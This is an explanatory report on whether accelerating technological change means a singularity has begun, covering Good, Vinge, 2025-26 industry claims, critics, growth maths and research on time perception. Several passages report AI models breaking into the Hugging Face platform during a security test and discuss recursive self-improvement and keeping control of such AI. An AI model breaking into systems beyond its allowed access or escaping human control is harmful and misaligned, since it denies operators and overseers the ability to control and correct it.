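# Does a lifetime of accelerating change show that a technological singularity has begun?

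## The lifetime argument and the idea of a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so far beyond human understanding, that people can no longer use past experience to predict what comes next. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly in connection with artificial intelligence (AI). Universities paid it little attention for a long time. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity* (2010) that most of the discussion took place in internet forums, popular books and independent workshops. The idea has since moved into the AI industry, where prominent figures said in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity had begun.

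Many people who have read none of this literature hold a similar belief because of what they have seen in their own lives. Someone born in 1960 was 17 when the Apple II home computer went on sale, 33 when the first popular web browser appeared, 47 when the iPhone launched and 62 when ChatGPT launched. Looking back, that person may well feel that little happened in their childhood and that everything is happening now. The lifetime argument is the inference from this feeling that technological change has been accelerating and has now become a runaway process.

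### The argument in numbered premises

Chalmers recommends writing speculative arguments out as premises and a conclusion, because a reader can then see exactly what an opponent has to deny. The lifetime argument comes out like this:

1. When I was young, technological change felt slow.
2. Today it feels fast.
3. The feeling tracks technology: change really has sped up.
4. The trend will continue.
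5. So a runaway has begun.

Premise 1 is open to doubt because it relies on the speaker's present memory of the past, and people make mistakes about time when they remember. One such mistake is telescoping, which means dating a past event too near to the present or too far from it. The speaker's baseline is also a problem. Children take whatever already exists for granted, so they don't see the television set that astonished their parents as a change.

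Premise 2 is safer as a description of how somebody feels. But the cause of that feeling is uncertain, since years may seem to pass faster to older people for reasons unrelated to machines.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is open to two doubts. First, we have to decide what counts as technological change before we can say that it sped up, and different choices can give different answers. The four launches above came 16, 14 and 15 years apart, which is little acceleration, but another list would have different gaps. Second, "sped up" can mean either bigger yearly gains or a higher percentage rate of growth.

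Premise 4 is open to the same doubts as any extrapolation. A trend that held for sixty years may hold for sixty more, or it may flatten.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not yet follow, because change could keep accelerating gently for centuries without outpacing anyone. To reach premise 5, the argument also needs either evidence that the acceleration is explosive or a cause that would make it so. The founding texts of the singularity idea differ on this point.

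### Von Neumann: a trend that seems to approach a limit

The earliest source usually cited is a secondhand account of a conversation with John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), published the year after von Neumann's death, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled that they had discussed the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that these trends made it look as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

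That single sentence is the only record of the remark. Ulam does not date the conversation, and because he doesn't put the words in quotation marks, it is unclear which of the two men supplied the term. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving in the ordinary way, as 1/x does at zero, and both men would have known this well. Later writers have made the remark more definite. Amnon Eden, in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), credits von Neumann with forecasting the arrival of the singularity, whereas Ulam wrote only of the appearance of approaching one.

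What von Neumann published under his own name points the same way. Von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for the magazine *Fortune*, wrote that an "accelerating industrial revolution" had met an absolute limit in the first half of the century. He located the resulting crisis in the world around technology, which had become too small and too badly organised for it. Machines that outthink people have no part in that diagnosis. The evidence, in both texts, is acceleration that von Neumann believed he could already observe. (The historian Henry Adams had projected a law of acceleration in much the same spirit half a century earlier.)

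Von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his views of the future by what Ulam calls "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Ulam reports that this method worked amazingly well for the politics leading to the Second World War and for the war's military events. After the war, von Neumann thought an almost immediate further calamity was extremely likely, but it did not come. The same method worked for one decade and failed for the next, which is a reason for caution about premise 4.

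### Good: a mechanism that needs no past trend

Irving John Good, a British statistician, made a different argument. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that a good enough machine could be used to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes the steps. Good thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, building one with the latent intelligence of a baby would be a matter of spending many times as much, and matching the baby Newton would take a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science.

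The most quoted version is from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good writes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

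Good's argument does not rely on the history of technology, so a feeling of acceleration is not evidence for or against it. If somebody built Good's machine after three hundred years of steady or even slowing progress, the loop would work just the same. And if no machine could do design work, the argument would give no reason to expect an explosion, even if technology had accelerated throughout every living person's lifetime.

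Chalmers restates Good's argument in three steps, each of which can fail: there will be AI at least as intelligent as people, then AI more intelligent than any person, then AI as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. The last step requires every generation of machines to produce a sufficiently better successor. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared this condition to the one for a nuclear chain reaction: each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers only half of another, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which never exceeds 2, and the process dies out. Machines that improve machines are therefore necessary for Good's explosion but do not guarantee it. Good allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought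 the odds were against one.

The argument also gives no date. Good guessed 1978 in the 1962 essay, and by 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. Neither prediction came true. These failures count against his timing but don't test the mechanism, because nobody had yet built the machine that would start it.

### Vinge: the mechanism joined to a trend

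Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, combined the two lines of thought. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, had already used the word "singularity" in 1983, but the 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, made it widely known. He described the singularity as the point at which people must discard their models of the world, brought about by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He thought such intelligence could come from intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between computers and their users, or biological improvement of the human brain.

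Vinge acknowledged his debts to von Neumann and Good. He thought von Neumann still seemed to have "normal progress" in mind, while Good had caught "the essence of the runaway". Yet Vinge based his own forecast largely on a trend, the remarkably steady improvement in computer hardware over several decades. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also acknowledged that engineers might prove unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. In that case, the curves would level off early in the twenty-first century and greater-than-human intelligence would never emerge.

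Chalmers did not trust the hardware curve as a guide to when AI would arrive. He thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody in 2010 had come close to the right algorithms. A reader can share his doubt about the timing and still accept the rest of Vinge's case.

Vinge's essay also contains a small version of the lifetime argument. He recalled that when he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months. He took this as a symptom of the approaching singularity. He conceded that he might just be losing his imagination with age, though he saw the effect in others too. His observation is premise 3, and his concession is the most obvious objection to it. Seeing the effect in others helps against that objection only if they were not also aging.

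### What the lifetime argument can and cannot borrow

Yudkowsky's essay sorts the later literature into three schools: accelerating change, best known from the inventor Ray Kurzweil and his law of accelerating returns; the event horizon, which is Vinge's idea that the future becomes unpredictable; and Good's intelligence explosion. He argues that the schools support one another in their moderate forms but conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who extends today's smooth curves to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which contradicts Vinge, and that smarter designers would not disrupt those curves, which contradicts Good.

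The lifetime argument belongs with the first school, but people who make it tend to draw the conclusion of the others. Eden finds that careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century combine acceleration, a discontinuity in human history, and superintelligence. A lifetime of quickening change could at best show acceleration. It is possible to accept some of these elements without the others. Eden cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts that complexity has grown at an accelerating pace since the first galaxies and expects superintelligence, but sees no reason to treat the next step as more important than earlier ones.

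Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, go further and argue that the whole dispute over whether AI will transform society is mainly about how history and technological change work, and less about technical facts. This describes the trend-based arguments well but Good's argument less well, because engineers can measure whether machines can improve machines, and by how much.

### Growth rates, exponential curves and the missing bend

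Both kinds of argument rely on words like "exponential" and "explosive", which have exact meanings. A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity grows in a year. If the rate stays constant, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time, about 35 years at 2% a year or 7 years at 10%. If the rate rises, growth is superexponential and each doubling takes less time than the last. Below, "acceleration" means a rise in the growth rate, except where absolute yearly gains are specified.

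The distinction matters because growth at a steady rate produces ever larger gains. If a measure of technology starts at 100 and grows at 2% a year, compounded continuously (with growth added at every instant instead of once a year), it reaches 100 × e^(0.02t) after t years, where e is about 2.718.

| Decade | Level at the end | Gain during the decade | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 122 | 22 | 2% |
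| Second | 149 | 27 | 2% |
| Third | 182 | 33 | 2% |
| Fourth | 223 | 40 | 2% |
| Fifth | 272 | 49 | 2% |
| Sixth | 332 | 60 | 2% |

With continuous growth at 2 percent a year, the sixth decade adds about 2.7 times as much as the first. The exact ratio is e^(0.02 × 50), or e, because the two decades are fifty years apart. A sixty-year-old who counts new things, such as devices to learn or habits to give up, would be right to report that far more happened in the last ten years than in the first ten, even though the growth rate stayed the same. Premises 1 and 2 would be accurate, and premise 3 would be true of absolute gains but false of the growth rate, without any runaway growth.

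It is reasonable to judge the strain of change by absolute gains, since nobody's capacity to absorb novelty grows by 2% a year. But those gains don't support the conclusion that a singularity has begun, because on the same curve every earlier generation that reached sixty could have made the same argument with the same ratio of 2.7.

An exponential curve also has no bend at which it "takes off", although it always seems to have one on an ordinary chart. On a chart of four hundred years of 2% growth, the line stays near the bottom for most of its length, and nine tenths of its height comes in the last 115 years. If the chart is redrawn to end a century later, the apparent bend moves a century later too. The bend comes from the choice of scale, since any stretch of the curve can be rescaled vertically to match any other stretch of the same length.

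A logarithmic scale removes the illusion. Equal distances on it represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate. The line curves upward if the growth rate rises and flattens if it falls.

Superexponential growth can, on paper, reach infinity at a finite date, while exponential growth cannot. Chalmers takes an example from an early essay by Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits would stop any real process well short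 of infinity, though perhaps far above human level. Growth can also accelerate without leading to a singularity, as it would if its rate rose from 2% to 3% over a century and then stayed there.

The rest of this report first sets out the claims made in 2025 and 2026, then takes the premises roughly in order. It covers how far the feeling of acceleration can be trusted, how to test it against a record, and how much one lifetime can show. It then tests premises 3 and 4 against long records of invention, population and output. The last part uses measurements of AI progress, AI's part in its own development, the economy and science to assess whether a runaway has begun.

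## What people mean when they say the singularity has begun

In 2025 and 2026, several AI company executives said outright that the singularity had begun. They gave different reasons and seem to have had different events in mind. Some of their critics responded to claims the executives had not made.

### The claims

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay posted on his blog that June, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. His main reason was that AI had begun to help with AI research. He wrote that scientists were reporting that AI made them two or three times more productive, and that the rate of progress would obviously be quite different if a decade of research could fit into a year. He called the present state "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".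 Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little or no human work. He conceded that the present state was not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. He also pointed to two other loops: the money that AI earns pays for more data centres, and robots may soon build other robots.

The productivity figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it relies on scientists' reports about themselves, and a faster scientist does not make a whole project equally faster. For example, if half of a one-year project is work that AI makes three times as fast, and the other half is waiting for experiments to run, the project takes eight months, a speed-up of 1.5 times. Altman presented the decade of research in a year as a hypothetical.

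Altman's essay is also inconsistent. He wrote that we were past the event horizon, which is the boundary of a black hole and has a definite location. But he also described technological progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve has no particular point where it takes off, so the steepness ahead is not evidence that something started in 2025.

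Thirteen months later, Altman was blunter, saying on the *Relentless* podcast of July 25, 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported that he compared the moment with a decade earlier, when he and his colleagues talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it. This is a small version of the argument from a lifetime of change, because it compares a present impression with the memory of an earlier one.

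Elon Musk, whose companies develop the Grok models, has said many times that the singularity has begun. In January 2026, he posted on X that we had entered the singularity and that 2026 was the year of the singularity, according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. In late July, he wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things" and repeated that we were in the singularity, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. He was replying to a post about recent advances, including an incident that month in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test.

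On November 22, Elon Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the occasion was a joke about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Two days earlier, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had announced a proof made with its model Claude. Musk did not say which model he meant and offered no other evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, traces Musk's talk of the singularity back to 2017. Since Musk has repeated the claim for nine years, it probably has little to do with that month's events.

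Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, used a weaker phrase in May 2026, when he closed a product presentation by saying that we were at "the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, asked him about it the same day, and Hassabis replied that to him the word "means the era that we're in". Under that definition the claim is true by definition and uninformative. His reasons were more informative. He said that AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks by themselves, and automated coding were starting to work, and that parts of science and mathematics were speeding up.

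A week later, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said he had chosen some "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments and economists prepare. He described what he saw in the labs as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents made engineers much more productive. He still expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of thinking, around 2030. In June he told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that in ten years we would realise we had been standing in the foothills.

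Other people close to the labs place the singularity in the future, and some expect it very soon. On the day of Musk's November post, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, warned that humanity could hardly keep control of an AI that improved itself without constraint. Ziua News' *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (2026), a Romanian commentary, noted that Musk thought the threshold had already been crossed, while Wang thought it was approaching. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of lectures that month. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises him as expecting much faster gains in AI capability "within the next year or two", once AI begins to automate AI research.

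*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a recorded discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, is more exact. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both say what would count as this event, and neither thinks it has happened. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so his view that it hasn't happened yet doesn't come from general doubt about AI.

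### The denials

Marcus's first complaint is that none of the speakers has defined the singularity. He is nearly right, since Altman's essay and Musk's posts contain no definition and the one Hassabis offered is empty. Marcus then tries several definitions and finds that none has been met. Companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring people again. The age of abundance that Musk promises has not come. People can still switch the systems off, and they have not undergone the merger with computers that Kurzweil calls the singularity. No machine surpasses people at everything, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would. Marcus counted at most two of ten tasks that such a machine ought to manage, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay or making a Nobel-calibre discovery, as within reach of the AI of mid-2026.

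These tests work well against Musk's claim that superintelligence is here. They are weaker against Altman's essay, because they all test for the end of the process and he claimed only that it had begun. By the same method, a reader in 1780 could have concluded that the industrial revolution had not begun, since most people still farmed and no railway existed. Marcus seems to see the difference, since he calls Hassabis's "foothills" the safer word.

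Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026), of the University of Sydney, object on technical grounds in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They use a definition from Vinge that requires a machine to improve itself repeatedly and to be more intelligent than humans, and they argue that current systems meet neither condition.

Riemer and Peter point out that a language model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay fixed once the model is in use. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the episode. To get a smarter one, people must start another training run, with new data, thousands of chips and a great deal of energy. This is accurate, but Good's argument requires only a machine that can design a better successor, not one that alters itself while it runs. A company that uses each model to help build the next could achieve this kind of self-improvement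 even if every individual model stayed fixed. Riemer and Peter accept that models already generate training data and write code for the systems around them, but reply that people still initiate every such step. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the work people still do and how fast that share is falling.

They deny that human and machine intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so asking which is more intelligent makes no sense. This is a good reason to distrust any announcement that AI has "passed" humans in general, but it doesn't undermine Good's mechanism, which only requires machines that are better than people at designing AI.

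Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, made a similar point in a reply to Musk that NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes in full. He wrote that we supposedly have superintelligence but no car that drives itself under all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. A reader answered that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training. LeCun's examples are strong evidence against "unequivocal" superintelligence but weak evidence against a takeoff, because a system could do AI research without being able to drive.

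In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blames the Hugging Face incident on badly configured security and calls the talk of a singularity hype. He grants that AI is slowly becoming the main means of improving AI, but says people have used tools to make better tools since the flint age, and programmers have done so for as long as they have had compilers. This is a serious objection to inferring runaway progress just from the existence of a feedback loop, since compilers helped to write better compilers for decades without causing it. The AI loop could still be stronger, because a compiler takes over one step of a programmer's work and AI may take over most of them.

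Brian Jackson, of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. He said the models in the incident were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. His test concerns human control, which people could keep or lose whether or not AI progress was accelerating.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. The widely quoted version of his remark includes no argument. It also ties the singularity to consciousness, which is not part of Good's mechanism or any growth curve.

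### A horizon that nobody feels

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the former Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, takes a position between the two camps. In a Business Insider interview quoted by The Week, he says he sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but he thinks today's AI lacks continual learning, the ability to retain what it learns while working.

Riemer and Peter describe the same limitation, and Bostrom draws a more careful conclusion from it. A recruit who forgets everything overnight can still write a lot of code, so the limitation weakens the loop without breaking it. The more AI research consists of long projects in which experience builds up, the more the limitation weakens the loop.

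Bostrom also doubts that anyone could know the moment of crossing. Somebody who falls into a large black hole crosses the event horizon without noticing, though from then on there is no way back. The comparison explains why ordinary daily life doesn't refute Altman, but it doesn't support him either, because a person who has not crossed the horizon also notices nothing. People who use the comparison tend to miss that an event horizon's location depends on what happens later, namely on whether light from that place ever gets out. Anyone who says we are past one is therefore predicting that no future course of events leads back to normal progress, and would need evidence about the future to justify that.

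In the Live Science article, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, says he thinks we could identify a singularity only in hindsight, because an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead from every point on it. Altman had used nearly the same image a year earlier to reassure his readers, but Seth makes sounder use of it, to argue that feeling we are at a critical moment isn't evidence that a singularity has begun.

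### Who gains from each answer

The executives have an obvious interest, because their companies attract investors, staff and customers with the prospect of machines that will soon do far more. Axios reports that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, and that several of Google's leading researchers left to found another start-up, Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine-learning research.

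The sceptics also have interests. Riemer and Peter direct a unit that sells courses to organisations, and the page carrying their article invites readers to order one. Marcus has made a public bet about what AI will be able to do. LeCun has founded a company that is working on an alternative to language models. Huang's interests are mixed, since Nvidia profits from the AI boom but could lose if alarm about runaway machines led governments to restrict AI.

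All this is a reason to give a statement from either side little weight on its own and more weight to any evidence offered with it, but it doesn't show that anyone is wrong. Hassabis's admission matters more than a general suspicion about motives because he was explaining why he chose that very phrase.

### Three schools in one word

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Sorting the recent statements into these schools shows that the speakers mean very different things by "singularity".

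Altman's essay draws on all three. The smooth curve and the forecast that technological progress "will keep accelerating" belong to accelerating change. "Past the event horizon" is Vinge's vocabulary, and the larval self-improvement is an early stage of Good's mechanism. Yudkowsky called such mixtures "Singularity paste" and found them very annoying. Musk's November post is closest to the event horizon, because he announces that a greater-than-human intelligence exists and doesn't mention rates of change. Hassabis's "soft self-improvement" is a weak form of the intelligence explosion, as is Axios's description of the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution.

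The three claims need different evidence. Accelerating change would require a long record of technology, the event horizon would require a mind superior to ours, and the intelligence explosion would require a measurement of how much AI contributes to better AI. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if it holds, is relevant to the event horizon but has almost no bearing on accelerating change.

Yudkowsky also complained that most other definitions he had seen were labels without arguments. His example came from an old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts, which defined the singularity as the time when technological progress is fastest, just before it starts to slow. Someone using this definition could agree with Altman that we are in the singularity and still expect the 2030s to be calmer than the 2020s.

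### Five readings and what would make each true

The claim that the singularity has begun can mean at least five testable things. For each, the table gives the evidence it would need and a recent statement that comes close to it.

| Reading | What would make it true | Closest statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology in general changes faster than before | Growth rates rise across many fields, chosen before anyone looks at the results | Altman: technological progress "will keep accelerating" |
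| 2. AI capability growth has sped up | The same yardstick rises more steeply for recent models than for earlier ones | Hassabis: agents and coding are starting to work |
| 3. AI speeds up its own development enough to sustain the acceleration | AI causes the speed-up, and each improvement makes the next one of the same size come sooner | Altman: "larval" self-improvement |
| 4. The whole economy has left its past growth path | World output grows for years at a rate far above its modern range | The age of abundance that Marcus disputes |
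| 5. Events have become unpredictable | Informed forecasters do much worse than they used to on the same kinds of question | Altman: "past the event horizon" |

Only reading 1 concerns technology as a whole, and it is premise 3 of the lifetime argument. Nobody has published an agreed threshold for it. Even a slight rise in growth rates would satisfy it, so reading 1 could be true without any singularity.

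Reading 2 doesn't specify a cause. AI could improve faster because companies spend more on chips and staff, in which case the speed-up would end when the money ran out. Reading 2 is also about growth, which many of the statements don't mention. "Superhuman at many things", for example, describes a level of ability. A model can reach a very high level through steady progress, and a field can speed up while its products are still poor.

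Anthropic has published a threshold for reading 3. Its safety policy calls for stronger precautions if AI compresses two years of AI progress into one. The threshold is useful because it specifies a quantity, but crossing it would not fully establish reading 3. If a company's pace doubles once and then stays there, ten years of progress take five, but progress does not keep accelerating. Reading 3 requires the pace to keep rising and AI to be the cause, since a company could also double its pace by spending much more.

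Which part of AI development feeds back also matters. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip designs, or the factories that make chips. AI will probably automate the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, roughly the time it takes to train a new model, while chip production has the longest because it requires new factories. An explosion could run on software alone, or it could also need better chip designs, or all three loops. So even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, an explosion is still possible, though it is more likely to be a slower one.

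In 2018, Christiano proposed a threshold for reading 4, to distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the recent rate of around 3%, output doubles in about 23 years. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be far faster than any past growth in the world economy, and neither doubling has happened. The test can't show that a slow takeoff is under way until the four-year doubling is complete, but growth that climbed to 8% or 10% and stayed there would already be a strong sign.

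Reading 4 can also become true much later than reading 3. Axios notes that a rapid explosion inside the labs might take much longer to change daily life, because companies must reorganise their work and people must decide when to trust the systems. So the rehiring at large firms that Marcus cites is some evidence against reading 4 but very little against reading 3.

Reading 5 is the hardest to pin down. A few surprising events do not establish it, since there have always been surprises. Its strong form is that nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know its next move, one would have to play as well as it did. But a spectator who could not guess a single move could still predict that it would beat an amateur, so an outcome can be predictable even if the steps leading to it are not.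 The speakers don't behave as if reading 5 were true. In the same essay that placed us past the event horizon, Altman forecast systems with novel insights for 2026 and suggested that robots able to work in the physical world might follow in 2027. Hassabis dates AGI to within a year or two.

### From a week of results to a self-improving loop

Much of the confusion comes from using evidence for one meaning of "singularity" to support another. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026), published on November 28, is a good example because it is carefully argued and flags the claims that nobody has checked. Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, lists what AI produced in six days of November: the claimed Riemann proof, rival proofs of another old conjecture, a proposal in quantum gravity, and the name of the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook. He says that his case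 does not need every item to hold up, because it rests on the pattern that AI now produces new knowledge and that some of this knowledge helps to build better AI. He writes that this loop "is what the word Singularity was always about".

The list shows what AI could do in November 2026, if the claims survive checking. To support reading 2, it would also need a comparison with earlier periods. Bauschard offers one and calls it the real headline. The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November, three months after a partial result in August. One interval can show only that progress was fast. Showing that progress is getting faster takes at least two intervals between comparable steps, and a partial result and a full proof are not comparable.

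Reading 3 requires an even larger inference. The most directly relevant mathematical result is a proof, released by OpenAI in October, about multiplying matrices, the basic operation in modern AI. The number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n raised to some power, and the proof lowers the best known power from about 2.37 to 2.25. For n = 10,000, this formula implies that the new method would need about a third as many operations. But the formula leaves out a constant multiplier, which was so large in earlier record-setting methods of this kind that nobody uses them on matrices of practical size. The proof is therefore an advance in mathematics, but it may not make any AI training run cheaper.

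To conclude from this that there is a self-sustaining loop, we would need to know how much sooner the next model arrives because AI worked on it, and whether the model after that arrives sooner again. Theorems don't provide that information, no matter how many there are or how deep they are.

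## Why change seems to speed up as people grow older

Premises 1 and 2 of the lifetime argument describe a feeling that change was slow in the speaker's youth and is fast now. This could mean either of two feelings. A person may feel that time passes faster than it used to, so that the last ten years flew by, or that the world changes faster, so that the last ten years brought more new things. Below, "felt time" means how fast the years seem to go by, and "felt change" means how fast the world seems to change.

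People can feel that change is speeding up without feeling that time is, and the reverse. Someone may find that a year in hospital dragged and still come home to a changed world. Most of the psychological research concerns felt time, but only felt change bears directly on premise 3, that change really has sped up.

### How much faster the years seem to go

Wittmann and Lehnhoff (2005), in *Age effects in perception of time*, used questionnaires to ask 499 people aged 14 to 94 how fast past periods had gone by, from very slowly to very fast. According to Scientific American, most people felt that time went quickly, and their ratings of the last week, month or year did not rise with age. Older people gave faster ratings only for longer spans, such as a decade. Age accounted for at most 10% of the variance in people's answers.

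Friedman and Janssen (2010), in *Aging And The Speed Of Time*, asked 1,865 adults in two countries how fast time seemed to pass and found much the same. Age made very little difference except to ratings of the last ten years. Jarrett (2010), in *Doubt cast on the maxim that time goes faster as you get older*, reports that among the Dutch participants, who made up most of the sample, age explained 4% of the variance in ratings of the last ten years and 1% for the speed of time in general, while feeling busy and rushed explained 10%.

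*Memory encoding for new information, not autobiographical memory load* (Teghil, Wittmann and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent study, and is smaller but more detailed. It tested 120 Italian and German speakers, twenty in each of six age groups from the twenties to the seventies and above. The correlation between age and how fast the last ten years seemed to pass was 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the last year it was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Without the participants in their twenties, the ten-year correlation fell to 0.05. So the effect in this sample came largely from the difference between people in their twenties, whose last ten years included part of their adolescence, and older people.

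Young people also say that time passes quickly. In *The Passage of Years*, Kosak and Hilbert (2021) asked 293 German students with an average age of 22 how fast the last five years had gone. The average answer was 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Two further samples, with average ages of 28 and 32, gave averages of 5.4 and 5.5.

A difference between age groups in how fast time seems to pass is weak evidence about technology. Sixty-year-olds and twenty-year-olds have lived through the same last ten years, so if those years felt faster to the older group, the difference comes from the people rather than the decade, unless the same technology affects old and young differently. Technology is a better candidate for explaining why nearly all age groups say recent time went fast. Testing that requires comparing people of the same age at different dates.

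*Sociohistorical Change in Urban Older Adults' Perceived Speed of Time and Time Pressure* (Löckenhoff, Drewelies and colleagues, 2021) compared 256 Berliners interviewed in 1990–1993 with a matched group of 248 interviewed in 2009–2014. Both groups averaged 77 years of age. Between the two periods, the city went through reunification and shifted from traditional industry towards high technology and services. The groups did not differ in how fast they felt time was passing, but the later group reported more time pressure, the sense of having too little time for what one needs to do.

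This counts against the idea that a faster-changing society makes time seem to pass faster. But the study covered only one city, its participants were mostly past working age, and its second round of interviews ended years before ChatGPT. Time pressure also doesn't always rise where technology advances. Löckenhoff and colleagues cite research from South Korea, where a five-day working week reversed an earlier increase, and from Britain, where people seem no more rushed than in earlier decades.

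### Explanations that have failed, and some that have not

The best-known explanation is routine. William James argued in the nineteenth century that young people constantly have new experiences and remember them vividly, while adult life turns into habits that leave little trace. An adult looking back on a recent year finds few separate memories, so the year seems short. If this is right, people with more memories of a period should feel that it passed more slowly.

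Kosak and Hilbert tested this in their three samples, which included 818 people. In two of them, participants first rated how fast the last five years had passed, then marked which of 26 major life events, such as a marriage or the loss of a job, they had experienced in that time. In the third, participants listed as many important memories as came to mind. Neither the number of events nor the number of memories was detectably related to how fast time seemed to have passed, although each sample was large enough to reveal even a small effect. Teghil and colleagues gave people 90 seconds to name events from the last ten years. Older participants named fewer, as James would have expected, but the number they named was unrelated to how fast the decade had seemed to pass.

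Landau and Ryu (2026) review this literature in *The time of your life* and report results that count even more strongly against the routine explanation. In four studies of a past summer or year, people who remembered more routine rated the period as faster in only half the samples. In three of the four, people who remembered more outstanding events said the period had gone faster, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The studies also tested an older moral idea, found in Seneca, that life seems short to people who waste it. The results contradicted this idea too, because those who felt they had grown most as people said the time had gone faster.

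Memory still plays some part. Landau and Ryu describe three experiments in which people who had grouped the past year's events into a few broad categories judged the year to have passed faster. Kosak and Hilbert cite their own earlier study, in which recalling many memories beforehand made the past seem slower. So people can use their memories to judge a period when prompted, but apparently don't when they answer spontaneously.

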